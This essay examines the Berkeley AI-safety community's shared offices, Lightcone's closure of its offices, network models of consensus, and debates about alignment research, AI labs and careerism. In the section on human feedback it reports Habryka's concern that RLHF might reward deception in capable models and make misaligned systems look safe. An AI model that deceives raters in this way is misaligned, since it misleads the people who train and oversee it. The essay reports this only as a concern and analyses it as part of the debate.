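Omega wrote that more than ten people, five of them Constellation members, had described a pressure to conform or defer, for example in conversations at lunch. When a reader objected that this was hard to judge, Omega agreed that the evidence was "a bit fuzzy" and explained that, to fit in, people felt they had to act as they thought funders and senior leaders wanted. Between five and ten people, two or three of them members, also said that others at Constellation and elsewhere saw them more as potential partners than as colleagues. Omega withdrew a related complaint about flirting after learning that the incident had not happened at Constellation.

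According to Omega, the pressure to conform was stronger at Constellation than at Lightcone or at Open Philanthropy's own offices. The presence of funders alone does not easily explain this difference, because Open Philanthropy's offices presumably had plenty of funders too. Grantmakers may inhibit conversation most when they sit among people who hope for grants, but the anonymous reports are too vague to settle this.

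A woman at ARC Evals, which had used Constellation while the team was getting started, gave a very different account. She felt very comfortable there and had never felt she had to defer, or that anyone cared more about her as a potential partner than about her ideas. She admitted she was socially close to Redwood and sometimes oblivious to things that bothered others. She also thought Redwood had made avoidable mistakes in managing its staff.

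Redwood gave Omega feedback on a draft of the critique and privately disputed the claim that Redwood's leaders did not treat work culture and diversity as priorities. *Critiques of Redwood Research*, a LessWrong post, directed readers to the critique, a public comment by Redwood chief executive Nate Thomas, and Redwood's anonymous feedback form. According to Omega, Thomas wrote that two people at Open Philanthropy had brought up Redwood's growth, and that he now thought growing so early was a mistake. Omega does not make clear whether the two had encouraged the growth or warned against it. A warning would suggest that a funder can share a building with a grantee and still criticise it.

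Others objected to how Omega made its case. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces* accepted anonymity for whistleblowing and very sensitive subjects, but argued that it is easy to abuse when authors accuse people of bad character or say that an organisation should stop hiring and raising money. Omega itself had warned readers not to assume that it was unbiased or had nothing to gain.

Each side relied on a small, unrepresentative group. People with complaints had more reason to talk to Omega, and the woman who defended Constellation was a friend of its hosts. Omega's decision to stay anonymous is modest evidence of the kind of hierarchy Habryka described, because at least two working researchers thought open criticism could hurt their careers, though they may have been wrong. An outsider could have learned more by sending every member of Constellation the same anonymous questionnaire.

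Omega also claimed that a speaker at a training camp in Berkeley in the winter of 2022–23 told newcomers that only Christiano had a good research agenda and that he sent all his ideas to Redwood. The speaker reportedly said they should therefore aim to work at Redwood, or at ARC if they were clever enough, but added that they were not. If a whole generation of researchers follows one person's judgement and that person turns out to be wrong, few people will be working on anything else.

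### How sharing results can lead a group to the wrong answer

A group can also settle on the wrong answer too early even when no one is deferring to others or trying to please them. Kevin Zollman showed this in *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007), using a computer simulation based on a model by two economists.

In the simulation, doctors can treat a disease with an old drug or a new one. They know that the old drug works half the time. They think the new drug works either 50.1 or 49.9 per cent of the time, but they don't know which. The true figure is 50.1 per cent.

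Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new drug is better. The simulation then repeats the same steps:

1. Doctors whose belief is above 0.5 give the new drug to 1,000 patients. The rest give the old drug.
2. All the doctors see their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to.
3. They update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence.

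The simulation ends when every doctor is almost certain that the new drug is better, or when every doctor has gone back to the old one. In the second case the group is stuck with the worse drug, because nobody is producing evidence about the new one any more.

Zollman compared different networks among groups of three to ten doctors. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. In a cycle, the doctors are arranged in a ring and see only their two neighbors' results besides their own. The complete network reached agreement faster but settled on the worse drug more often.

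A single round shows why. Suppose ten doctors all try the new drug, and each thinks there is a 55% chance that it is better. The probabilities below follow from the model's rules.

| Links between the ten doctors | Patients whose results each doctor sees | Chance that a given doctor gives up after one round | Chance that all ten give up at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 5% | Almost zero |
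| Cycle | 3,000 | 15% | Under 3% |
| Complete network | 10,000 | 24% | 24% |

In the complete network, the doctors all see the same results, so one unlucky round makes them all give up on the better drug. In the cycle, some doctors almost always keep using it, and their later results can bring their neighbours back to it. Doctors with no links rarely give up on it after one round, but those who do never learn that they were wrong.

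Zollman later compared this with the history of research on stomach ulcers. For decades, some scientists thought bacteria caused ulcers and others blamed stomach acid. In 1954 a prominent specialist examined tissue from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living in the stomach, and persuaded most of the field to drop the idea. He had used a stain that does not show the bacteria well. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later showed that bacteria were the main cause, and won a Nobel Prize in 2005. If fewer scientists had read the 1954 study, or more of them had been stubborn, someone might have found the bacteria sooner.

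### The narrow conditions under which this happens

The new drug in Zollman's simulation is only a tenth of a percentage point better than the old one. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the model with many other values, at least 10,000 times for each setting (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). With ten agents and 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51 per cent of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5 per cent and above.

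The cycle's advantage in accuracy also shrank as the group grew. With 100 agents and Zollman's original success rates, agents in the complete network found the better option in 99.12 per cent of runs, while those in the cycle found it every time. But agents in the complete network took an average of 20 rounds to reach agreement, compared with 1,977 in the cycle.

Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that fewer links help only when a problem is hard for the group, because the group has few members, each member collects little data at a time, and the options are almost equally good. On easier problems, fewer links only slow everyone down. They also described related models in which more links help. In one, agents often try the option they think is worse, and in another, biased agents try to mislead the rest.

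AI alignment may well meet the conditions for a hard problem. In 2022 the field was small, experiments gave weak evidence about whether an approach would work on much more capable systems, and researchers could rarely show that one approach was clearly better than another. But nobody has measured these factors in a way that could set the model's parameters, and alignment researchers have far more than the model's two options.

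Applying the model to offices requires a further inference, because its links represent who sees whose results. Alignment researchers who post their results on LessWrong can see each other's wherever they work, so they were already densely linked in this sense before Lightcone opened an office. Sharing an office mainly lets them see more of each other's unpublished work.

The model also leaves out status. Its agents look for the better option, report their results honestly, and change their minds only in response to evidence. Habryka worried about people adopting an opinion because it is safer. This could be worse than anything in the simulation, since someone who copies an opinion adds no evidence but may look like another independent supporter. The model therefore cannot confirm his account of Berkeley, but it does show that a close community can go wrong even when everyone in it is honest.

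### The cost of working apart

One of Redwood's projects illustrates the choice between following other researchers and ignoring them. Redwood tried to train a language model never to write a passage in which someone got hurt, and fell well short. Omega was not surprised, because machine learning researchers had failed for almost a decade at similar and often easier problems. The group thought Redwood could have saved time and money by reading more of the earlier work and talking to those researchers.

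Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, defended its choice of problem. He said that much good research comes from people trying things others expect to fail, and that colleagues had advised him against many of his most successful projects. But he agreed that Redwood should have abandoned its approaches sooner. The team had once lost a few weeks to a version of a problem that specialists already knew about.

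Redwood was close to Open Philanthropy and ARC but had weaker links to mainstream machine learning. This may have helped it persist with an idea that others had given up on, but it also meant the team learned some things late. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) describes the same tension in general terms. A field needs people to try different approaches for a while, but whatever keeps them doing so can also delay agreement on one that works. Delay is a bigger problem for researchers who expect AGI soon.

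A research community can keep several approaches alive without keeping people apart. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest that scientists could keep exploring options that look worse, or require more data before accepting or rejecting a theory. *The Mix Matters*, which builds on Zollman's model, studies scientists who move towards their colleagues' views when they disagree. In its simulations, this habit harms research only if the scientists mostly pursue whatever they already think is most likely to be true. A funder could therefore let everyone in a shared office eat together, and pay some of them to work on approaches that most of the others doubt.

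### Disagreement in person and online

A shared office could also make people more independent by exposing them to objections they would not meet online, where they can ignore a critical comment or stop reading a writer they dislike. Someone who explains their plan at lunch has to answer the person opposite, and the two can find out in a few minutes whether they disagree or are using a word differently. A private conversation also leaves no public record, so a researcher can try out an unpopular opinion without being permanently linked to it.

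In *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus*, Zollman (2012) used two further models to study whether more contact between people who disagree helps them agree and get closer to the truth. It did so only in some cases, so he advised against unqualified support for more contact.

How much disagreement people encounter in an office depends largely on whom the host admits. Anyone can post on LessWrong, including people who think the whole field is mistaken. Lightcone mostly admitted people in good standing, and pressure to exclude awkward people may have removed some of those most willing to contradict others. The office's users could easily find someone to dispute a technical argument, but they probably met fewer people who doubted their shared assumptions. They could read those critics online but did not have to answer them.

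Researchers can further narrow their range of contacts by seeking out others like themselves, as start-ups did at the co-working hub's lunches. A host could counter this by inviting critics for a week at a time and seating them with people they disagree with.

Hosts can also protect independent judgement by collecting written opinions before a discussion. Before a group discusses a research plan, everyone could write down how likely they think it is to work, and the host could then read out the estimates without names. Newcomers would then commit to an estimate before hearing what senior people think. Grantmakers could likewise collect each adviser's written opinion of a proposal before the advisers talk to one another.

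## Why Lightcone closed the offices

Habryka and Pace never published a finished explanation of why they closed the office. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* consists mostly of Slack messages they sent to the office's users in January 2023. Pace wrote his in a hurry and edited them lightly. Habryka's longest message was his list of worries from October 2022. A team member commented that they were still sorting out their thoughts and had decided to share their reasoning right away rather than polish it first.

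Some readers admired Lightcone for changing course despite the real sacrifice involved, and one wanted Habryka's list published as a separate post. Another was unhappy that an announcement about offices included the claim that the whole community might be doing great harm. One reader went through the reasons in detail and pointed out that they covered only the harms, which made a wrong conclusion likely. That is a fair criticism of the messages as an assessment of the office, though Lightcone wrote them for people who already knew the office's benefits.

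Pace and Habryka also had different reasons for leaving. Pace later wrote that most of the time, even in the last six months, he had thought the office's users were worth supporting. He wanted to move on mainly because he thought Lightcone could do something greater. Habryka doubted that the office was improving the world at all. Another organisation should have taken over the office if Pace was right, but if Habryka's fears were justified, it might have been better for nobody to run it.

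### Pace's practical reasons

Pace disliked splitting his week between the office and the Rose Garden Inn. That was a reason to hurry the planned move to the Inn, which would have put everything on one site, but it does not by itself explain why Lightcone cancelled the move.

He also found it hard to experiment with an office. He might want to help people start more projects, teach them useful concepts or raise the standard of argument, but promising people desks mostly meant agreeing to provide them and not interfere. Someone who runs a four-day workshop every month can change the guest list and timetable each time, and would have had about nineteen attempts while the office was open. Lightcone had one office, and any large change would have disrupted the people who relied on it.

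Lightcone also gave long-term support to people it barely knew, such as the MATS scholars. Pace would have preferred to meet them at a short workshop first. He imagined replacing the office with a kind of permanent festival, with events, workshops and retreats for different groups, and perhaps a small office for independent alignment researchers.

These are good reasons to run a different kind of place, but they don't show that the office was harmful. A festival would also have drawbacks. Labs that became neighbours at Jussieu took at least two years to start publishing together more often, and festival guests would leave after a few days, too soon for that to happen.

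Pace did not think cost had much to do with the decision. He defended the spending, even that of the last six months or so, when the team already expected to do something quite different afterwards. He thought uncertainty about a project was not a reason to run it at half speed.

### The office as an amplifier

Habryka had thought of the office as a way to amplify an existing community. Its value depended heavily on effective altruists, rationalists and alignment researchers being roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. If they were, helping them do more of the same was one of the best things Lightcone could do. Even before FTX collapsed, he had begun to doubt that they were on track, and the collapse made his doubts much stronger.

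His argument fits a short formula:

V = A × N − C

The value of the office in a year (V) depends on the net effect of everything the community does that year (N), the fraction by which the office increases that effect (A), and the cost of the office (C). If the community does more harm than good, N is negative, and a better office makes things worse because it increases the net harm by a larger fraction.

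In this example, only the office's cost of $1.4 million a year is a real figure. Suppose the office makes the community 2 per cent more effective, and that the community's work is worth $500 million a year if it is doing good. The office then adds $10 million a year before costs. The table gives the office's expected value if there is some chance that the community is doing harm instead.

| Chance that the community does harm | If the harm is $500 million a year | If the harm is $1 billion a year | If the harm is $2 billion a year |
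|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +$8.6 million | +$8.6 million | +$8.6 million |
| 10% | +$6.6 million | +$5.6 million | +$3.6 million |
| 20% | +$4.6 million | +$2.6 million | −$1.4 million |
| 30% | +$2.6 million | −$0.4 million | −$6.4 million |
| 40% | +$0.6 million | −$3.4 million | −$11.4 million |

If the possible harm is four times the possible benefit, a 17 per cent chance of harm makes the office a bad idea, even though the community is probably doing good. Someone who fears that the community is bringing dangerous AI closer may well think the harm would be larger than the benefit. Habryka never gave a probability, writing only that it was high enough that he could not justify the effort, energy and money.

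The cost of the office hardly affects this result. If it doubled, the chance of harm needed to make the expected value in the middle column negative would fall from 29 to 24 per cent. This supports Pace's view that cost was a minor consideration. The formula also supports his dislike of half measures, as long as cost rises in proportion to the size of the office. If a full-sized office has a positive expected value, an office half the size has half that value. But if the expected value is negative, it is best to close the office, because running it at full size for another six months would add to the expected harm.

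One commenter objected that the formula treats the community as a single thing. The office helped some groups much more than others, so it could have done good even if the community as a whole was doing harm. To allow for this, Lightcone would have to multiply each group's net effect by how much the office helped that group, then add up the results. Habryka's argument works best if the office helped every group about equally, and he did describe Lightcone's efforts as growing the things around it "pretty indiscriminately".

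Lightcone could have responded by choosing its users more narrowly. In the table's case with a 30 per cent chance of harm and a possible harm of $1 billion, the office loses $0.4 million a year. Suppose half of the office's effect comes through people whose work has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful, and half through people whose work has a 50 per cent chance. The first group adds $3.5 million in expectation and the second subtracts $2.5 million. A smaller office for the first group alone, at half the cost, would be worth $2.8 million a year, which is better than keeping everyone or closing.

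This alternative depends on how well Lightcone could tell the two groups apart. The smaller office would break even if 53 per cent of the users Lightcone admitted belonged to the better group, only slightly better than choosing at random. If the possible harm were $2 billion, the share would have to be 82 per cent. Pace wanted "a far more discerning boundary" around whatever he built next, so he evidently thought he could choose users better than Lightcone had.

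Even choosing the offices' users well might not help if the harm comes through the community as a whole. Pace compared Lightcone to the marketing department of a company whose chief executive is stealing money. The department may do its own work well, but it still keeps the company going. He expected projects he distrusted to capture Lightcone's resources indirectly, whoever used the offices. For instance, a careful researcher might make the field more respectable and so help a reckless company recruit. If such effects are large, closing the offices is better than restricting who can use them, but Pace did not estimate their size.

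### FTX as a typical case

Habryka thought FTX was unusual mainly in its scale. He saw the habits behind it throughout effective altruism, including laxness about honesty and a readiness to pursue aggressive plans because a naive calculation of their consequences favoured them. He said he was not confident about the details.

A reader asked how an office could contribute to another such disaster, and Pace described one way. Someone clever, charming and unethical gains good standing in the community and gets into the office. Capable people there agree to work for this person because they expect to do good, and end up doing something corrupt.

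The reader doubted this because they believed Bankman-Fried had gained his standing by giving money away. Pace replied that Bankman-Fried had also spent years among effective altruists, held the kind of ethical views they respected, and persuaded well-regarded members of the movement to work for him and fund him. Pace expected that Lightcone would have let Bankman-Fried in if the office had existed five years earlier, when he was starting his trading firm, Alameda Research.

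This is a believable account of how a fraudster could use an office to recruit, but Pace did not claim that it had happened at Lightcone. The same reader pointed out that Bankman-Fried might have done something terrible without encouragement from effective altruists.

One enormous fraud is also weak evidence of how common dishonesty is in a movement. To show that FTX was typical, Habryka would have needed to count how many of a range of the community's organisations, including those that had caused no scandal, behaved similarly. FTX is better evidence that the community's leading members could not recognise a dishonest donor.

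### Human feedback and commercial AI

Habryka also feared that some alignment research was making AI more dangerous. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers use the ratings to train the model to give answers people like. According to *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the EA Forum, all the labs used some version of this method on models such as ChatGPT, and it worked well.

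A language model that has been through only its first stage of training often rambles or ignores instructions, which makes it hard to sell. Habryka guessed that RLHF had fixed this, brought a lot of money into AI and perhaps started a race between Microsoft and Google. He also thought RLHF could make badly aligned systems look safe while they were still weak, so that people would worry less about alignment. In more capable systems, RLHF might reward deception, since a false answer can please a rater as much as a true one.

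Habryka wrote in October 2022 that RLHF would lead to new products and bring lots of money into AI research. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, and investment in AI has grown enormously since. It is hard to say how much of that growth alignment researchers caused. Companies had strong commercial reasons to make their models follow instructions, and someone else would probably have found a way. If alignment researchers brought a useful product forward by a year, they are responsible for the effects of having it a year earlier, not for all the growth that followed.

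*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* expresses some of Habryka's pessimism about RLHF. It argues that RLHF will fail on systems more capable than people, because people will not be able to judge those systems' work reliably. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* argues that selling products complicates learning how to align AI, and questions whether the resulting methods are suited to preventing a catastrophe.

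Whether research of this kind does more good than harm depends partly on how hard alignment is. One commenter had become far more optimistic about alignment and therefore concluded that Lightcone's effect had been large and positive. Another objected that even if alignment were easy, that would not show that Lightcone had helped. A third explained the connection by saying that if ordinary experimental work can solve the problem, the researchers Lightcone supported do more good by improving safety than harm by speeding up AI. If the problem is very hard, on this view, their work achieves little for safety but still speeds up AI.

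Experts still disagree about which of these is true. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, told the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours that ordinary techniques will probably prevent catastrophic misalignment. He thinks catastrophe is plausible enough to spend his career working on it, but knows of no compelling argument that it would happen by default. If Shah is right, much of Habryka's case against the research is much weaker, but his worries about honesty and status still apply.

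### The founding of the AI companies

Habryka would have felt better about a world without DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and he believed his community had helped create all three. He thought talk of the dangers of AGI had mostly excited people about building it. It also seemed to him that people worried about AGI were responsible for a large share of the progress towards it. He allowed that their worry might not be the cause, since the community also attracted people who were unusually intelligent or open to strange ideas.

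One commenter accepted the claim for Anthropic but was less sure about OpenAI and DeepMind. As the commenter remembered it, the evidence for OpenAI was that important people had talked at effective altruism events, and for DeepMind that Yudkowsky had accidentally persuaded one founder to work on AGI. Neither shows that the company would not have existed otherwise.

Readers also disagreed about how much the community had sped up the arrival of AGI. One, who was very angry about it, estimated about five years. Another had once heard Habryka talk about the subject and wondered whether he believed the speed-up was more than a decade. The reply was that this had a probability of about 3 per cent, because computing would have become cheap enough for someone else to try the same methods within ten years.

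*What just happened?*, a later essay, makes a case similar to Habryka's. It describes how a practical style of alignment research helped the three companies push towards AGI "under the banner of safety", and says this is apparent even to outside writers such as Sebastian Mallaby and Karen Hao. But in another discussion on LessWrong, a defender of the three companies argued that without them Google Brain, Meta and Nvidia would have led the field, with chief executives who cared less about the risks. Someone who accepts this could still regret the speed-up, but would have to weigh the lost years against the more careful leadership.

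A reader who recruited people into AI safety in France asked what events from more than seven years earlier had to do with closing an office in 2023. Lightcone answered that FTX had collapsed within the past six months and that OpenAI and Anthropic were central to a harmful race. The office had also led people to take jobs at those companies, and Lightcone called this "a huge component" of what it did.

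That surprised the reader, who had assumed that the office discouraged such work. Another commenter had the impression that people there thought it was bad to bring AGI closer. Both could be true, since someone can hold that view and still join a company to work on safety. MATS had listed the three companies among the places where its scholars might work. But Lightcone published no count of users who joined them, and some would have joined anyway, so nobody can tell how much of the companies' progress the office was responsible for.

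The French recruiter also disliked vague criticism of "field-building", which seemed to blame people who had done nothing wrong, and wanted Lightcone to name who had done the harm. The messages were specific about Anthropic, at least. Habryka understood the company's plan as building advanced AI to become a leading developer, then behaving better than the others when it mattered. He did not think the plan was doomed, but it required trust in Anthropic's leaders, and he felt only marginally better able to judge their character than that of FTX's leaders. Pace complained that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was attracting far more money and staff than anyone else in the field while barely explaining his views on alignment.

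Anthropic's later record partly supports both sides. In February 2026 the company dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Habryka had feared much the same from a company in a race. In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower progress at the most advanced companies. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (ANI, 2026) reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embed outside evaluators. Defenders can cite this as a benefit of Anthropic's position, because a smaller company's appeal would probably have had less effect on OpenAI.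 Neither event settles the argument, because Habryka doubted that the world is safer than it would have been without Anthropic. If the company made the race faster, its call for restraint may undo only part of the harm, and the call does little good unless companies slow down.

### Research meant to make alignment look legitimate

Habryka thought many people who said they did alignment research mainly wanted to make the subject look respectable. As a result, he wrote, researchers argued about how a paper would affect other people when they should have asked whether it contained anything true and useful about aligning AI. He was also suspicious of how often alignment research looked just like research that makes AI more capable, because a researcher who presents the same project as both gains credit with two groups.

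One commenter thought Habryka was exaggerating and guessed that only 10 to 20 per cent of the field was seeking legitimacy. The commenter counted MIRI, Redwood, most independent researchers and Anthropic's research on the inner workings of models as trying to make progress. Habryka replied that, measured by funding and full-time staff, about 70 per cent of the field was seeking legitimacy. He had helped assess applications to the Long-Term Future Fund, and said that legitimacy was the most common reason he saw people give for doing a doctorate.

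Another reader suggested that the two were defining the field differently. The commenter may have meant a core of committed alignment researchers, while Habryka also included academics, funded students and Anthropic staff who work on making models more capable. This could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Suppose the whole field has 1,000 people, including a core of 300, of whom 15 per cent seek legitimacy. For Habryka's 70 per cent to be right, 94 per cent of the other 700 would have to seek it. The reader thought the difference in definitions might account for 10 to 30 per cent of the gap.

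Habryka had also put all of DeepMind's alignment work in this category, and Rohin Shah objected. Shah agreed that a good part of the work, especially his own, aimed to convince people that the problem was real, and he stood by it. But he estimated that it took up only about 10 per cent of the effort of DeepMind's two alignment teams, or closer to 20 per cent during an earlier project on goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

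Habryka was surprised, because he remembered Shah telling him that most people he worked with at DeepMind were trying to persuade others. Shah thought he had probably been talking about his collaborators on that one project, and Habryka agreed there was a decent chance he had misunderstood. Habryka added that he cared more about people's motives than about how they divided their time. Shah did not know how to measure motives, but guessed that persuasion made up 10 to 50 per cent of the motivation on his teams.

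The exchange weakens Habryka's claim about DeepMind, because he had based it largely on a remark he may have misread. Shah has an interest in defending his own teams, but he knows far more than Habryka about their daily work. Shah thought the real disagreement was about whether DeepMind's experiments were useful, which he expected Habryka to doubt.

Seeking legitimacy can also be worthwhile. Some years earlier, Shah had argued that a method for aligning AI is useless if the people who build AI systems ignore it, so the field needs credibility with them. One commenter thought such efforts had backfired when people left out the possibility that AI might kill everyone. Companies could then adopt the language of safety without dealing with the main danger. Shah's argument is a good reason for some researchers to spend time on persuasion. Even Habryka called this reasonable, though he objected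 to a field in which most people did it.

### Careerism and a narrower range of plans

Pace thought effective altruism was turning into a "moral maze", an organisation where people get ahead by managing impressions. He had the impression that more people at the office and at events were looking for an interesting, well-paid job with pleasant colleagues, or had noticed that funders were handing out money with few checks. He believed writers on the EA Forum increasingly wrote to show which side they were on, and less often to explain how the world works. Habryka complained that effective altruists had recruited so aggressively in the Bay Area that they displaced much of the rationality community, which he trusted more to think clearly about AI.

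Pace's evidence was mostly anecdotal. For instance, someone with less than a year in the community had listed "Biorisk", the study of dangerous pathogens, as an area of expertise on a conference profile. A reader thought this was trivial, since the conference app gave little guidance and people may have listed what they were working on. People who want a good job can also do good research. Careerism is most dangerous where nobody can tell good work from bad, because careerists can then succeed without doing good work.

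Pace also said he distrusted several projects, including FTX, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the public career of Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement. He admired MIRI, CFAR and the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, but thought they had closed or lacked support.

A philosopher who had been at Oxford in the movement's early days replied that, by Lightcone's own reasoning, Pace had this backwards. If talk about AGI had sped up its development, much of that talk had come from the institutions Pace admired. MacAskill and the Centre had contributed to work on global health and farm animals, which the philosopher thought had clearly gone well. This is a strong objection to Pace's list but a weaker one to Habryka's position, because Habryka counted his own work on LessWrong among the things that might have done harm.

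In the comments, Habryka criticised MacAskill at length for caring too much about prestige. An acquaintance of MacAskill's disputed this and thought he took on public roles out of duty. After talking to MacAskill, Habryka corrected some details but stood by most of what he had written. Outsiders had little way to check such judgements of character, which came from long experience inside the movement.

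Finally, Habryka believed that people in the community could no longer seriously discuss some of the best plans for avoiding extinction. His examples were slowing AI progress, making people more intelligent, and "pivotal acts", meaning drastic steps that would stop anyone from building dangerous AI. He partly blamed himself, because he had made LessWrong look more respectable and feared that people now expected its discussions to be respectable too.

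He received private requests to delete posts, which is fairly good evidence that some influential people wanted a narrower discussion. The requests don't show that the discussion had become much narrower, since he described them as pressure on him and published his complaint on the same site. Two of the three plans could do great damage if they went wrong, so some reluctance to discuss them may have come from caution about the plans.

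### What closing the office changed

The commenter who believed the resident organisations had quickly found money for a new office asked what Lightcone expected to achieve by closing the offices, since the organisations' work would continue much as before.

Later events partly confirm this. FAR opened its own shared office, FAR Labs, within months. According to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — FAR Labs Office Space*, Open Philanthropy recommended a $280,000 grant for it, about what Lightcone's office had cost in ten ordinary weeks. In late 2023, *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space* invited applications from one to three more organisations and "perhaps a handful of independent members". Lightcone had given keycards to more than 100 people, many of them independent, so the closure probably hurt independent researchers more than the organisations.

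If other offices replaced most of what Lightcone provided, closing its offices had little effect, good or bad. In the invented example, a community that does $1 billion of harm a year does $20 million more because of the office. If a new office restores 80 per cent of that effect, closing the old one prevents $4 million of harm. If the community is instead doing good and the office adds $10 million of benefit, closing it loses $2 million.

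By the same reasoning, if users could replace the office so quickly, opening it may never have amplified the community much, in which case Habryka had less to regret. But the office was probably easier to replace in 2023 than to start in 2021. By 2023 funders knew that researchers wanted an office, and the organisations knew one another and had seen how to run one.

Lightcone chose to close the offices, which freed its staff for other work whether or not it changed much for Berkeley. When it announced the closure, people were still using the office, and Pace expected its main funder to keep paying. *Fundraising for Mox*, an appeal for a later workspace in San Francisco, lists the Lightcone Offices among shared spaces that have failed or are failing, but they did not fail in the usual commercial sense.

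In early 2025 a reader asked why Lightcone was prioritizing Lighthaven, its conference campus, if the office had been harmful. Lightcone answered that it still believed in bringing people together in person, but regretted its first choice of community to support. The campus had only 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's own team, and Lightcone felt good about supporting all of them. It thought giving everyone from the old office the same services again would probably do more harm than good.

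## Other shared workspaces in Berkeley

Researchers in Berkeley still had places to work together after the Lightcone Offices closed. Constellation was already running downtown, FAR Labs opened the same month, and Lightcone was turning the Rose Garden Inn into Lighthaven. The three spaces differed in whom they admitted, how long people could stay and who paid. None appears to have offered free, open-ended access to a large number of individuals, as the Lightcone Offices had.

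### How Constellation began

Redwood Research created Constellation so that longtermist organisations would share knowledge and work together. In an early hiring post on the EA Forum, Redwood named ARC, MIRI and Open Philanthropy as organisations whose people often worked in the office. Redwood's board then consisted of its chief executive, Nate Thomas, and the leaders of two of those organisations, Paul Christiano of ARC and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. Redwood could therefore expect those two organisations to send people, whereas Lightcone had opened its office to find out whether anyone would come.

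Four of the five kinds of job advertised in the post were wholly or partly for the office, including an operations manager and a sous chef. Redwood ranked the jobs by how much it wanted more applicants at the time, and it put a generalist who would work for both Redwood and Constellation ahead of research and engineering staff, at the top of the list. Running the office evidently took up a good deal of the young research group's attention, as it did at Lightcone.

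In June 2023, when Constellation was still a Redwood project, Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, awarded it $3 million for its office space. According to *Constellation*, Open Philanthropy's public description of the grant, professionals from roughly 20 organisations worked there, as did some of the funder's own staff. Redwood was therefore running a building where its main donor's staff worked, which prompted complaints about conflicts of interest. Redwood no longer runs the office, which now belongs to the Constellation Institute, an independent charity. The institute still has close ties to Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The institute's interim chief executive, Nicole Ross, previously worked there and at the Centre for Effective Altruism.

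### From paying rent to paying for programmes

Open Philanthropy later recommended $3.2 million for Constellation's general support. According to Good Ventures' *Constellation*, two grants in June 2024 totalling $16.75 million were for research, workshops on AI alignment, residencies and fellowships, and the running costs of these programmes. The four grants total $22.95 million, nearly eight times what Lightcone's office cost over its whole life.

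Only the 2023 grant can be compared with Lightcone's costs, because it was specifically for an office. If it covered one year and about 100 people came in each week, Constellation received $2,500 a month per weekly user, while Lightcone spent about $2,900. The two offices may therefore have cost about the same per person, but the one-year period is a guess, and Constellation also received rent from tenants such as Open Philanthropy.

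The 2024 grants would have covered the cost of Lightcone's office for 12 years, based on an ordinary month. Constellation could spend that much because it was no longer mainly providing desks. A fellowship has to pay for people's time as well as their workspace, and it needs staff to choose the fellows and supervise them.

### Over 200 people a week

Constellation's job adverts are the best public record of its growth. According to an undated advert, *Site Operations Lead*, the workspace hosted over 100 people a week on four floors of a downtown office building. A second advert with the same title mentioned five floors. By June 2026, Constellation's *Expression of Interest* gave a figure of over 200 people a week from dozens of organisations, including universities, companies and government bodies. Hundreds of other researchers came for shorter visits each year.

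The comparable figure for Lightcone in the summer of 2022 was about 40, or up to 60 with guests, so Constellation is now at least three times as large, and possibly five times. It has come closer than Lightcone did to the hub of perhaps 500 people that a Lightcone team member imagined in 2021. But Constellation has not explained how it counts people, so the total may include those who come only for a weekly talk.

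Most of these people probably have little contact with each other. If 200 users were spread evenly over five floors, only about a fifth of all possible pairs would work on the same floor. Each floor would hold 40 people, as many as Lightcone's whole office held in a typical week. Roche and colleagues found that start-ups more than 20 metres apart in a co-working hub influenced each other no more than start-ups on different floors did. Constellation's users may therefore have no more close neighbours than Lightcone's users had, and depend on meals and events to meet everyone else.

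Constellation provides lunch and dinner, employs an executive chef, and holds a weekly seminar on subjects such as technical research, governance and security. In November 2025 it also ran a one-day workshop where people from industry could question safety researchers.

Constellation has a large staff to do all this. The job site that carried the June 2026 advert listed 49 employees, about one for every four weekly users. Lightcone assigned half a staff position to its office, plus some help from contractors. At Lightcone's ratio, 200 weekly users would need two and a half positions. Most of Constellation's employees do work that Lightcone did not attempt at its office. Eight of the people on Constellation's staff page run research programmes, and four, including the chef, look after the site. Even so, Constellation offered its site operations lead a salary of $100,000 to $140,000, more than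 the $75,000 a year that Habryka counted for Lightcone's staff time.

### Entry through a fellowship

Constellation offers individuals several ways in, most of them with an end date:

- The Astra Fellowship pairs people who are new to research with senior advisers in technical safety, governance, strategy or field-building. It is in person and fully funded.
- The Visiting Fellowship pays full-time AI safety researchers to work from the building for three to six months, with little fixed structure, so that they can get to know other users.
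- The Generator Residency, which began in summer 2026, brings in generalists for three months.

New organisations can instead apply to an incubator that provides office space, help with operations and introductions to experts. Constellation also gives ongoing access to "select individuals and teams", but its list of programmes does not include criteria for this.

Lightcone learned little about people from its short application form before giving them a keycard. A fellowship gives the host several months to see how someone works. It also has a set end, so the host can invite the best researchers to stay without having to tell disappointing ones to leave. The workshop that Pace proposed for MATS scholars had the same purpose. But someone with a family or a permanent job elsewhere may find it easier to visit an office occasionally than to move to Berkeley for three months.

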